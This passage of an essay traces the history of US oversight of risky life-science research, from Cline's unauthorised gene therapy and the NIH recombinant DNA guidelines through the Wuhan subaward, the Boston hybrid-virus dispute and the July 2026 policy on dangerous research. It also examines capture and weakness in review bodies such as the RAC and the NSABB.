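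Martin Cline's breach was far more serious. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding healthy genes to patients' bone marrow. His university's IRB had been considering a proposal since 1979 and rejected it in July 1980 because it wanted more animal studies first. That month, without the board's approval, he treated two young women with beta-thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, one at a hospital in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. He also used recombinant DNA, which the Jerusalem hospital had not agreed to. The treatment helped neither patient, though it does not seem to have harmed them.

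The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October. Cline resigned as head of his division, lost some of his federal grants, and for three years had to attach NIH's findings against him to every new application. That was a heavy punishment for a scientist who depended on grants, and colleagues will have noticed it. But it fell on him alone, and the university kept its funding. It also came after two people had been treated, which is the usual weakness of a penalty imposed through funding. An IRB can refuse approval beforehand, but it can't stop a doctor from going abroad to treat patients.

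### Companies that volunteered

Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, the year NIH issued its guidelines, but the guidelines did not cover it. Bills to extend them to private industry failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978, partly because of lobbying by scientists. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily. A company could set up its own biosafety committee, register it with NIH and submit its plans for review, and NIH would protect its trade secrets.

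The leading companies mostly took part. Eli Lilly, which was going to manufacture Genentech's insulin, asked NIH's advisers for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, and got it. Lilly had good reason to ask, because voluntary compliance was less of a burden than the statute Congress might pass after an accident, and it would need the FDA's approval to sell the insulin anyway. Nobody discovered a serious breach, but NIH had no right to inspect companies' laboratories, so, like the clean record of the 1974 moratorium, this is weak evidence that they complied.

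The 1978 race to produce human insulin better shows how much the guidelines constrained researchers. Copying natural human genes required very strict containment, so a Harvard team had to take its materials to Porton Down, a former British germ-warfare laboratory, where its experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech and its academic partners won the race by building the gene from chemicals, which let them work under much lighter restrictions. Genentech had other reasons to prefer the chemical method, so the rules don't fully explain its choice, but they clearly slowed its rivals.

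### Embryos: no money, no review

The government can also refuse to fund a whole field, but it then loses its influence over privately funded work in that field. American embryo research is the clearest example.

In 1975 the health department barred itself from funding research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. The board concluded in 1979 that such research could be acceptable under certain conditions, including the same 14-day limit that Warnock recommended five years later. In 1980 the government let the board lapse but kept the requirement. Because every application still needed approval from a board that now had no members, NIH funded none of them for the next 13 years. Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

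The new freedom was brief. Since 1996 an annual spending law has included the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which bars the health department from paying to create human embryos for research and from funding research that destroys embryos or knowingly puts them at risk.

Neither measure made anything illegal. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981 at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, without a federal research grant, and IVF now accounts for close to 100,000 American births a year. Federal law requires clinics to report their success rates and screen donors for infections, but no national body licenses them. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, the company Geron helped fund the work, which he did in a separate laboratory to avoid using federally funded equipment.

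Opponents of embryo research in the United States got some of what they wanted, since taxpayers did not pay for it and the field probably grew more slowly. But privately funded researchers there may face their university's committees and state law, or hardly any review at all, whereas Britain licenses privately funded embryo research too.

### A spending clause that binds private money

The 2015 clause on heritable genetic modification restricts the FDA's budget instead of a scientist's grant. Normally, a company may start a clinical trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for a trial that would deliberately give an embryo a heritable genetic change, and the law treats such an application as never received. The 30 days therefore never begin, and the trial cannot lawfully start, whoever funds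 it. By renewing the clause each year, Congress has in effect banned these trials for more than a decade without passing a permanent law.

The clause also stopped mitochondrial replacement, a technique meant to keep women from passing on a serious disease through their mitochondria. These parts of a cell supply its energy and carry a few genes of their own. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. His team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules against it. She had a boy in April 2016.

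In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. The boy's parents had declined further testing of his mitochondria unless he needed it medically, so other doctors learned little about whether the treatment was safe. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, legalised the technique in 2015. The HFEA then licensed a clinic in Newcastle and approved patients one at a time. In 2025 the doctors there reported eight births and a programme for following the children's health. The American rule delayed the technique in the United States and led one family to have it done where nobody reviewed it.

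### The Wuhan subaward

Public money can also pass beyond the reach of its conditions through subawards, which are shares of a grant that the recipient passes on to a partner. NIH has a direct agreement only with the first recipient, which must make sure that the partner follows the rules.

Between 2014 and 2019, EcoHealth Alliance passed about $600,000 of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had let the institute's work on hybrid bat coronaviruses continue as long as EcoHealth reported any hybrid that grew much better than its parent. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, says in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that agency staff had misgivings when they cleared the work. In one experiment, a hybrid made mice with a human receptor sicker than the parent virus did. NIH told Congress in 2021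 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in its 2018 progress report, and that NIH was misreading the growth data. EcoHealth's next progress report, due in 2019, arrived almost two years late.

NIH then asked for the laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them, and the Wuhan institute did not provide them. The health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in 2023, and barred EcoHealth for five years in January 2025. The ban was severe for EcoHealth, which relied on federal grants, but the Wuhan institute, a Chinese state laboratory, could manage without American money, and no penalty could get NIH the notebooks.

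The hybrids in that grant were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have been its source. PolitiFact (2026) reports that the origin of the pandemic virus is still in dispute, and quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale as seeing "zero credible evidence" that it came from a gain-of-function experiment. Oversight failed wherever the virus came from, because NIH would have had to learn of anything dangerous in Wuhan from a partner organisation's late paperwork. In May 2025 the agency stopped approving new foreign subawards until it had a system for funding and tracking overseas partners directly.

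### Boston and the question of who paid

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. They wanted to find out whether the spike made Omicron mild. The hybrid killed eight of the ten mice infected with it. The original strain killed all the mice given it, and Omicron killed none.

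Newspapers reported a new virus with an 80% death rate. This was misleading because the mice used are unusually vulnerable and the original strain was deadlier. NIH complained, more seriously, that it had learned about the experiment from the news. The university answered that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, that the university had paid for it, and that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus. The paper acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said these had only supported developing tools and techniques.

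Both sides had a point, because the hybrid was deadlier than one parent and milder than the other, so whether it had gained a function depended on which parent you compared it with. It was also unclear whose money had paid for the work, since a federally funded laboratory cannot easily separate the cost of one experiment from the cost of the skills and equipment it uses. That month, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported critics' complaints that the 2017 federal review framework operated largely in secret and ignored projects without government funding.

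### A policy that barely got started

The Biden administration responded in May 2024 with a policy that was to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy to the pandemic and to concern about the American-funded work in Wuhan. Scientists would check their own proposals against two categories: specified experiments on a long list of dangerous agents, and work that might give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic. The funding department would then review proposals in the second category. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

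On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime and gave officials 120 days, until early September, to write new rules. Reason (2025) reported that month that the deadline had passed without new rules. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

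Meanwhile, NIH halted research without settled rules. In June 2025 it told institutions to identify potentially dangerous work. Its definition, reproduced on the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page, covered research on an infectious agent that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility." NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists rarely consider it a likely cause of a new pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use live pathogens.

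### The policy of July 2026

The main change is in the definition. Earlier rules mostly began with a list of agents, so a scientist could look up whether hers was on it. The new policy covers any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or even materials, and asks what the research might do to it. Seven outcomes count:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
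- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

These seven are almost the same as those in the government's 2012 rules, but they can now trigger a ban for any agent, rather than extra scrutiny for 15 listed agents.

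Besides involving one of the seven outcomes, the research must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a major loss of farm trade. If it is, the ban applies when the research aims at one of the outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it. Research that could only potentially produce an outcome needs review first. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood".

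A microbiologist might want to know how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug. The obvious method is to grow them in the drug and study the survivors, which is very likely to produce resistance, the third outcome. Whether an agency may fund her therefore depends on whether a resistant strain that escaped from her laboratory could seriously harm society. If she decides that it couldn't, she signs a statement saying so and her proposal proceeds normally.

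If she is less sure, she and a committee at her university write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is interested in funding her, they add a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous. Both go to the new federal review body, whose members include specialists in law enforcement and cybersecurity as well as biology and medicine. The policy requires the body to publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. In a public health emergency, or for work critical to national security, it can review a project within 30 days.

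Once she has the money, her university's committee checks on the project at least once a year. If the bacteria do something unexpected that may bring the work under the definition of dangerous research, she must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The penalties are much larger than anything Cline faced. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as her employer's. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that allows triple damages and lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A junior researcher who knows that her supervisor signed a false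 statement could have a financial reason to report it. This may do more than the audits to uncover violations, since NIH learned of the 1977 and 1980 breaches only after someone talked.

The policy also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or with institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere outside the United States. For other foreign projects, the agency must first decide whether local oversight is good enough. These rules would presumably have barred the Wuhan subaward.

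These conditions mostly do not reach private work. The Boston scientists would now have to assess their experiment even if the university paid for all of it, because the university takes federal money. The university would also have to report the experiment if it fell into either category. The government only strongly encourages a company without federal funding to set up similar oversight, and warns that refusing may count against it if it later applies for money. The GAO has urged the government for years to make a single body responsible for assessing the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that the government had not done so by December 2025. Two of the bills introduced in Congress that year would have created an independent board, but only to approve federal funding.

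The policy also does not cover most purely computational work, even when it is federally funded. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology. It also describes an open letter that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others had signed the month before, asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such a law would catch a dangerous design when someone tried to have it made, regardless of who funded the computing.

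### The dispute over the new rules

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected the day after the policy's release. It called the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Inconsistencies in the policy's text support its criticism. The section on definitions describes the plan that accompanies potentially dangerous research as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research, although the policy elsewhere lets agencies fund it. The policy also gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another.

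Lipsitch, who does not favor weak rules, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, suspects that it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally. She also points out that researchers often can't predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it. A scientist who faces a five-year ban for a wrong prediction may well choose a safer subject. Gronvall argued earlier, in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), that policymakers worry too much about laboratories and too little about the viruses evolving in nature.

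The government replies that a list is always out of date. An unlisted agent can still become dangerous in the laboratory, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the shift from listed pathogens to consequences as the centre of the new approach. HHS, the health department, says that the policy protects work on vaccines and treatments, and that taxpayers should not fund research that could endanger them. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has also argued that funding agencies will no longer review their own work.

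The last claim is only partly true. The review body is separate from any one agency, but the agencies set it up together, and each still makes the final decision on its own grants. Creating a fully independent body would require an act of Congress, as Reason's article on the order observed.

The government's principle of judging research by its consequences is easier to defend than the rules it has written. As the Boston experiment shows, the name of a pathogen reveals little about what someone is doing with it. But a list of pathogens lets scientists know in advance whether the rules cover their work, while the new definition depends on a judgement about harm to society, on which sensible experts could disagree. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewritings of the definition in 13 years. The evidence on benefits is also thin. The GAO found wide agreement that this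 kind of research carries risks, but no such agreement on how far it has directly led to vaccines or drugs, so neither side can show what benefits will be lost under the ban.

The policy's effects depend largely on how the agencies apply it. In its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promises to lift the suspension once the guidance and the review body are in place, and the paused projects can then go through review. If the tuberculosis projects pass quickly, the critics will have been too pessimistic. If they don't, the policy will have stopped a good deal of research that hardly anyone considered a pandemic threat, while a company using its own money can still do the experiments that people fear most.

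### Four ways around a funding condition

| Route | Case | How the work escaped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder | American IVF after 1980 | Patients and private investors paid instead of NIH | A large industry grew up without a national licensing body |
| Another country | Mitochondrial replacement, 2016 | A New York team transferred the embryo in Mexico | The FDA told the clinic to stop marketing the technique |
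| Another category | Boston University's hybrid virus, 2022 | The university classed the work as its own, and as no more dangerous than the original virus | NIH complained after reading about it in the news |
| Silence | EcoHealth and Wuhan, 2018 to 2021 | By NIH's account, EcoHealth did not promptly report a hybrid's growth | The government barred both organisations from funding, but never got the notebooks |

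## National expert committees and capture

A university biosafety committee can judge its own laboratories, but in 1976 few such committees had a member who had joined DNA from two organisms. On their own, these committees would probably have disagreed as widely as the ethics boards that reviewed the same VA study. A national expert committee can set one standard and bring together the few people who understand a new method. If it meets in public, it also leaves a record that applicants, journalists and judges can use.

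A national expert committee's advice usually binds no one. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) made recommendations to the director of NIH, who could reject them, and scientists obeyed the resulting rules because NIH controlled their grants. Capture is a harder problem. The people who understand a new method are mostly the people who use it, so a committee that knows enough to judge the work will tend to include people who want it to go ahead.

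### Other reasons for a lenient decision

Captured reviewers put the interests of the people they review ahead of the public's. But a committee can be just as lenient for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

Reviewers may share the applicants' outlook. Molecular biologists who trained in the same laboratories tend to worry about the same dangers and miss the same ones, without thought of their own advantage. A committee of such reviewers should change its mind when someone with different training points out a danger it missed, whereas a captured committee has a reason not to.

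A committee that lacks staff, time or information may also approve a dangerous project because nobody told it about the danger. More money and stricter reporting would help in that case, but they would do little if its members preferred not to know.

Politicians may instead be in charge. Elected officials who overrule a committee may want more research or less, depending on who is pressuring them, and keeping researchers off the committee won't stop them.

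### Rules built on guesses

NIH set up the RAC in October 1974, as Paul Berg's committee had asked, and filled it with scientists, some of whom already used recombinant DNA. A subcommittee under David Hogness of Stanford, who was copying fruit-fly DNA in bacteria, helped write a first draft of the rules in the summer of 1975. Many biologists thought the draft was weaker than the terms agreed at the Asilomar meeting, and about 50 signed a protest. The RAC started again and wrote a stricter version that December. NIH issued the final Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

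The Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard precautions, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment relied on bacteria that would die if they escaped. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. EK2 used a version so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people. The first EK2 strain needed a chemical that the gut does not normally supply, and bile killed it.

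Scientists could use stronger biological containment (EK) in place of stronger physical containment (P), or the reverse. To copy random fragments of monkey or human DNA, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. Nobody had an EK3 strain, and few institutions had a P4 laboratory, which is why the Harvard insulin team travelled to Porton Down. The Guidelines also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment.

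Nobody had measured the risks these levels were supposed to match, though the levels looked precise. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the Asilomar meeting, recalled that the analysis of benefits and hazards was locked up in "concentric circles of ignorance." Fredrickson, who signed the Guidelines as NIH director, put the remark at the start of his own account.

### From P4 to P1 in four years

In June 1977, specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chair, Sherwood Gorbach, reported a consensus that foreign DNA could not accidentally turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to make a working protein in a bacterium than people had feared.

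Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the most direct test, in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons research centre. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA gave none of the mice a polyoma infection. Some injected preparations with two joined copies did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus itself.

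NIH lowered most of its containment requirements at the end of 1978, shortly before the polyoma results were published. From January 1980 scientists could do most K-12 experiments at P1. By 1982 NIH had exempted many of them and replaced its bans with case-by-case review.

### Did the committee learn, or did it let its colleagues off?

Berg and Maxine Singer describe scientists who imposed strict rules when they knew little and relaxed them as they learned more. No known harm has occurred since then, which supports their approach. But a committee can guess right for bad reasons, so a good outcome alone does not show that its reasoning was sound.

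Critics saw a contest for control of the technology. In *Dealing With Experts*, published in the magazine of a radical scientists' group, Park and Thacher (1977) objected to the experts' hold on the debate. Wright's *Molecular Politics*, which compares American and British policy between 1972 and 1982, describes corporations, scientists and other interests competing to shape the rules. Wright points out that the participants at Falmouth agreed K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but several still worried about other routes to harm, such as engineered DNA moving from K-12 into hardier bacteria. Gorbach's short summary reached Congress and the press long before the full proceedings did, and people used it as if it had cleared the whole technique.

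Sheldon Krimsky, who also wrote a history of the controversy, complained that scientists had defined the hazard narrowly enough to manage it themselves. Yi places him among several critics who fault the Asilomar meeting for treating risk as a technical matter and leaving out ethical and social questions. The committee's experiments tested whether bacteria might escape and make someone ill, but did not address how a government might use the technique in a weapons programme or how commercial money might affect universities.

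A fair test of capture is whether reviewers with less to gain would have decided differently. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group was close to such a panel, since it included trade unionists and members chosen to represent the public, as well as scientists. In 1979 it adopted a scheme from the biologist Sydney Brenner that judged each experiment by three estimates: the chance that the engineered organism would get into a person, the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and the damage it would then do. As a result, Britain greatly relaxed its controls, at about the same time as the United States.

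In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged the RAC to 25 members and brought in people from outside the field, including critics. Krimsky served until 1981. The enlarged committee continued to relax the rules. In 1981 two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the Guidelines voluntary, a change that a captured committee would be expected to welcome. But after hearing objections, the RAC voted in February 1982 to keep them compulsory for NIH's grantees.

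Both comparisons are imperfect. Each country feared losing the new industry to the other, so the British group was under some of the same pressure, and Califano's outsiders were a minority who depended on the scientists for data. Still, the relaxation of the laboratory rules seems to have come mostly from learning, though people who wanted to get on with their work sped it up. A more detached panel might have taken a year or two longer. Wright and Krimsky have a stronger case about the questions that the committee never asked, one of which soon caused trouble.

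### Potatoes in court

Frost damages crops partly because some common bacteria carry a protein that helps ice form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein and asked to spray the altered bacteria on a potato field. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) supported the request by 7 votes to 5 in October 1982. NIH's director sent the plan back, and in April 1983 the committee approved a revised version by 19 to 0.

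Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, sued. In May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, blocked the test, and an appeals court upheld that part of his order the following year. The courts found that NIH had not properly assessed the possible effects on the environment, as federal law required, but they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. NIH's record contained little more than a sentence on the possible spread of the bacteria.

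The committee was made up largely of laboratory scientists who knew how to contain bacteria but had little expertise in ecology, which they needed to judge an experiment that would release bacteria outdoors. Shared outlook explains this gap in the review better than capture does, since the members had no obvious stake in protecting potatoes from frost and had nearly rejected the plan the first time. Adding a few ecologists might have been enough to fix the problem, but it was addressed only because an outsider had the right to sue.

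The field tests finally went ahead in 1987 under the Environmental Protection Agency's oversight and caused no known harm. In 1985, Advanced Genetic Sciences had already injected similar bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland without permission, and the agency fined the company.

### Gene therapy in public

After Martin Cline's unauthorised treatments, the RAC took on the review of gene therapy. In 1985 it published a long list of questions for applicants, including how they would choose patients fairly and what they would tell the press. It then reviewed each proposed trial in an open meeting. The first approved treatment began in September 1990, when NIH doctors gave four-year-old Ashanti DeSilva her own white blood cells with a working copy of a gene that her immune system needed. The FDA also had to approve the trial, but it reviews trials in private. The RAC's meetings let other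 researchers and the public hear what might go wrong.

Politics interfered with the committee's review at least once. In December 1992, after a senator lobbied on behalf of a woman dying of a brain tumour, NIH director Bernadine Healy allowed her an experimental gene treatment that the committee had not yet reviewed. The decision was humane, but it showed applicants that they could bypass the committee.

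Companies and many researchers found a second review tiresome. In 1996 Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. It survived, but in 1997 it shrank to 15 members and lost its role in approving trials. From then on, it could discuss novel trials, but only the FDA could stop them.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and diet. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania safety trial of a gene therapy meant for babies born with the severe form. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene into the artery that supplies the liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

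The RAC had discussed this trial in 1995. Two of its reviewers worried about giving the virus to fairly healthy volunteers, and the researchers agreed to deliver it into a vein instead of straight to the liver. The FDA later had them switch back to the liver, and nobody told the RAC.

FDA investigators concluded that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the team should have halted the trial and consulted the agency. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of related viruses. James Wilson, who led the research institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the work. The university disputed many of the findings but paid the government about $517,000 to settle the case in 2005.

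NIH then asked researchers across the country about trials that used the same type of virus. It learned of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of these to NIH at the time, although its Guidelines required immediate reports. Many had told only the FDA, which treats such reports as confidential, and some companies had wanted NIH to keep the reports secret too.

Wilson's well-known financial interest may have affected how his team saw the risks, but it does not show that the RAC was captured. The committee had asked for a safer method, then lost track of the trial. By the time Gelsinger volunteered, NIH had taken away the committee's power to decide and was doing little to check whether researchers were reporting. Commercial interests had helped to weaken the committee, so weakening a review body can have the same effect as capture even when none of its members are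 corrupted.

NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* came from a working group that Varmus set up in response, which included scientists, clinicians, bioethicists and members of the public. From late 2000, a trial could not enrol anyone until the RAC had completed its review. The agencies also built a shared database of adverse events.

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government, thought gene transfer had become routine. Its *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) describes the field as unusually heavily regulated, and its *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) notes that the RAC by then had only an advisory role. The institute recommended keeping the RAC's extra review only for trials with new kinds of genetic material, carriers or delivery, according to Bio-IT World's *The Mainstreaming of Human Gene Transfer* (2013).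 NIH narrowed the reviews in 2016 and ended them in 2019, when it renamed the committee and gave it a broader brief on emerging technologies.

This seems a reasonable way for a review body to end, because doctors had run hundreds of trials, an outside panel had examined the case for ending its reviews, and the FDA still had to approve each trial. But patients in the next unusual trial will depend on the FDA, which discusses its concerns in private.

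### The board that changed its mind

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research open to misuse. NIH runs its office and had helped fund the two experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Most flu researchers strongly opposed the recommendation, and on this evidence the board had not been captured.

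On 30 March 2012 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reversed itself, voting unanimously to support full publication of Yoshihiro Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 to support Ron Fouchier's. Members had some good reasons. Fouchier's new version made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, a point many people had misunderstood. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health authorities who needed them, so leaving the details out would have kept them from people trying to spot a dangerous strain in nature.

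Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, remained unpersuaded and complained in a letter to NIH, which soon leaked, that the agency had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result it wanted. NIH rejected the charge. The board had heard at length from people who favoured publication, but Osterholm thought it had heard too little from independent experts who did not.

The difference between the two votes helps to test his complaint. A third of the members held out against the paper that worried them more, which suggests that they were still judging the science, since the board should have treated both papers alike if NIH had simply got its way. But an agency that controls what members hear beforehand doesn't need to control their votes. The board probably changed its mind for reasons that most of its members sincerely accepted, after a meeting that an agency with a stake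 in the answer had organised.

The NSABB then did not meet until October 2014. That July, NIH had ended the service of 11 of its original members. The agency said it wanted fresh expertise, which was reasonable after so long, but the move also reminded the remaining members that NIH could end their service.

### Four projects in eight years

In 2016 the NSABB recommended a new federal review for the few experiments that might create a pathogen both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people. It also called for a public advisory body to oversee the policy and a way to cover such research regardless of who funded it. The health department's framework of December 2017 provided the review but applied only to projects seeking the department's funding.

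GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains how the review worked. Staff at a funding agency checked the proposals they were considering funding. If they "reasonably anticipated" that one would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, they referred it to a group of officials from across the department. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the research.

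By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 funding pause had halted, one linked to Kawaoka's laboratory and the other to Fouchier's. The group cleared them in 2018, and the public found out in February 2019 from a journalist at *Science*. The group would have allowed the third with extra precautions, but NIH funded a revised version that avoided making an enhanced pathogen.

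GAO's 2026 audit put the total at four projects by July 2025. Researchers had changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. The review therefore constrained the projects referred to it, but nobody outside NIH can tell how many should have been referred. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 projects a year on agents listed as especially dangerous, but most of those projects would not have made anything more dangerous, so they are a poor guide to the right number of referrals.

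GAO's 2023 audit judged the framework by five tests that it also uses for nuclear safety.

| GAO's test | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Ability to perform reviews | The group saw only what funders referred, under a phrase that nobody had defined |
| Transparency | The department did not disclose who the reviewers were or how they applied the criteria |
| Technical expertise | The auditors could not tell, because the membership was secret |
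| Independence | NIAID had its own internal committee to decide on referrals |
| Enforcement authority | The advice was not binding, but NIAID wrote the group's conditions into the two bird flu awards |

Leaving "reasonably anticipated" undefined mattered a good deal. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria clear, but NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases for further review.

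The department published short descriptions of the projects it funded. Officials said they kept the rest private to protect applicants' ideas and because some staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. The threats were a serious reason to withhold names, but a weak reason to withhold reviewers' qualifications or a general account of how they weighed risks, which is what the auditors asked for. As of December 2025 the department had not acted on that advice. In its later audit, GAO found that agencies in a related programme already sent the White House a fuller account of risks and precautions. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

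The framework's definition was also narrow, and a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 could fall outside a strict reading of it. In 2023 the NSABB urged the government to cover pathogens that are only moderately contagious or lethal. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* quotes the board's warning about an "overemphasis" on agents that are both highly contagious and highly lethal.

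### The referrals that never happened

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) examines three NIH awards to EcoHealth Alliance, the non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It reports that NIH referred none of them to the health department's review group.

One of the three shows how staff could decide not to refer an application. On 30 April 2020 NIAID staff noticed that an EcoHealth application mentioned possible enhanced pandemic pathogens. They asked EcoHealth about it the next day and got an answer on 5 May. On 7 May they decided that the work did not qualify, though they noted that this might change. They required EcoHealth to stop and tell them if certain results appeared. Staff never sent the application to NIAID's own committee on such research, despite the instruction to err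 on the side of inclusion.

The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction, but did not assess whether the decision was wrong, because judging the science was outside the audit's scope and expertise. The staff may have been right about the experiments. But they wanted to fund the project, and they relied on information from the people seeking the money when they decided that nobody else needed to review it, so outside reviewers had no chance to resist capture.

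### When the funder is also the overseer

NIH polices biomedical research that it also wants to succeed. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and split up its functions, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI models has a similar conflict, because the department also promotes American industry.

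There is a case for leaving both jobs with NIH. It understands the science, and its threat to withdraw a grant is quick and frightening. A separate regulator would need its own experts, and many of them would come from the same laboratories. NIH has also shown, in Cline's case, that it can act against its grantees. But the conflict of interest is greater when NIH reviews its own staff's experiments.

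In 2022 Bernard Moss, a leading poxvirus researcher at NIAID, told *Science* that he planned to put genes from a deadlier strain of mpox into a milder one to find out what made the virus severe. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for details. According to the committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents About Risky MPVX* (2024), officials kept saying for nearly a year and a half that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment. But NIH's own biosafety committee had approved it on 30 June 2015 and recorded the approval in its minutes.

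The committee's Republican staff published their findings in June 2024. The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research* reports that they accused the agencies of deliberate deception. The health department answered that the experiment had never taken place and that the committee knew this. The staff replied that they had seen no documents to prove it. Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* adds their estimate that the new virus could have killed 10 to 15% of the people it infected. The article also notes that, even so, the work would not have counted as research on a potential pandemic pathogen.

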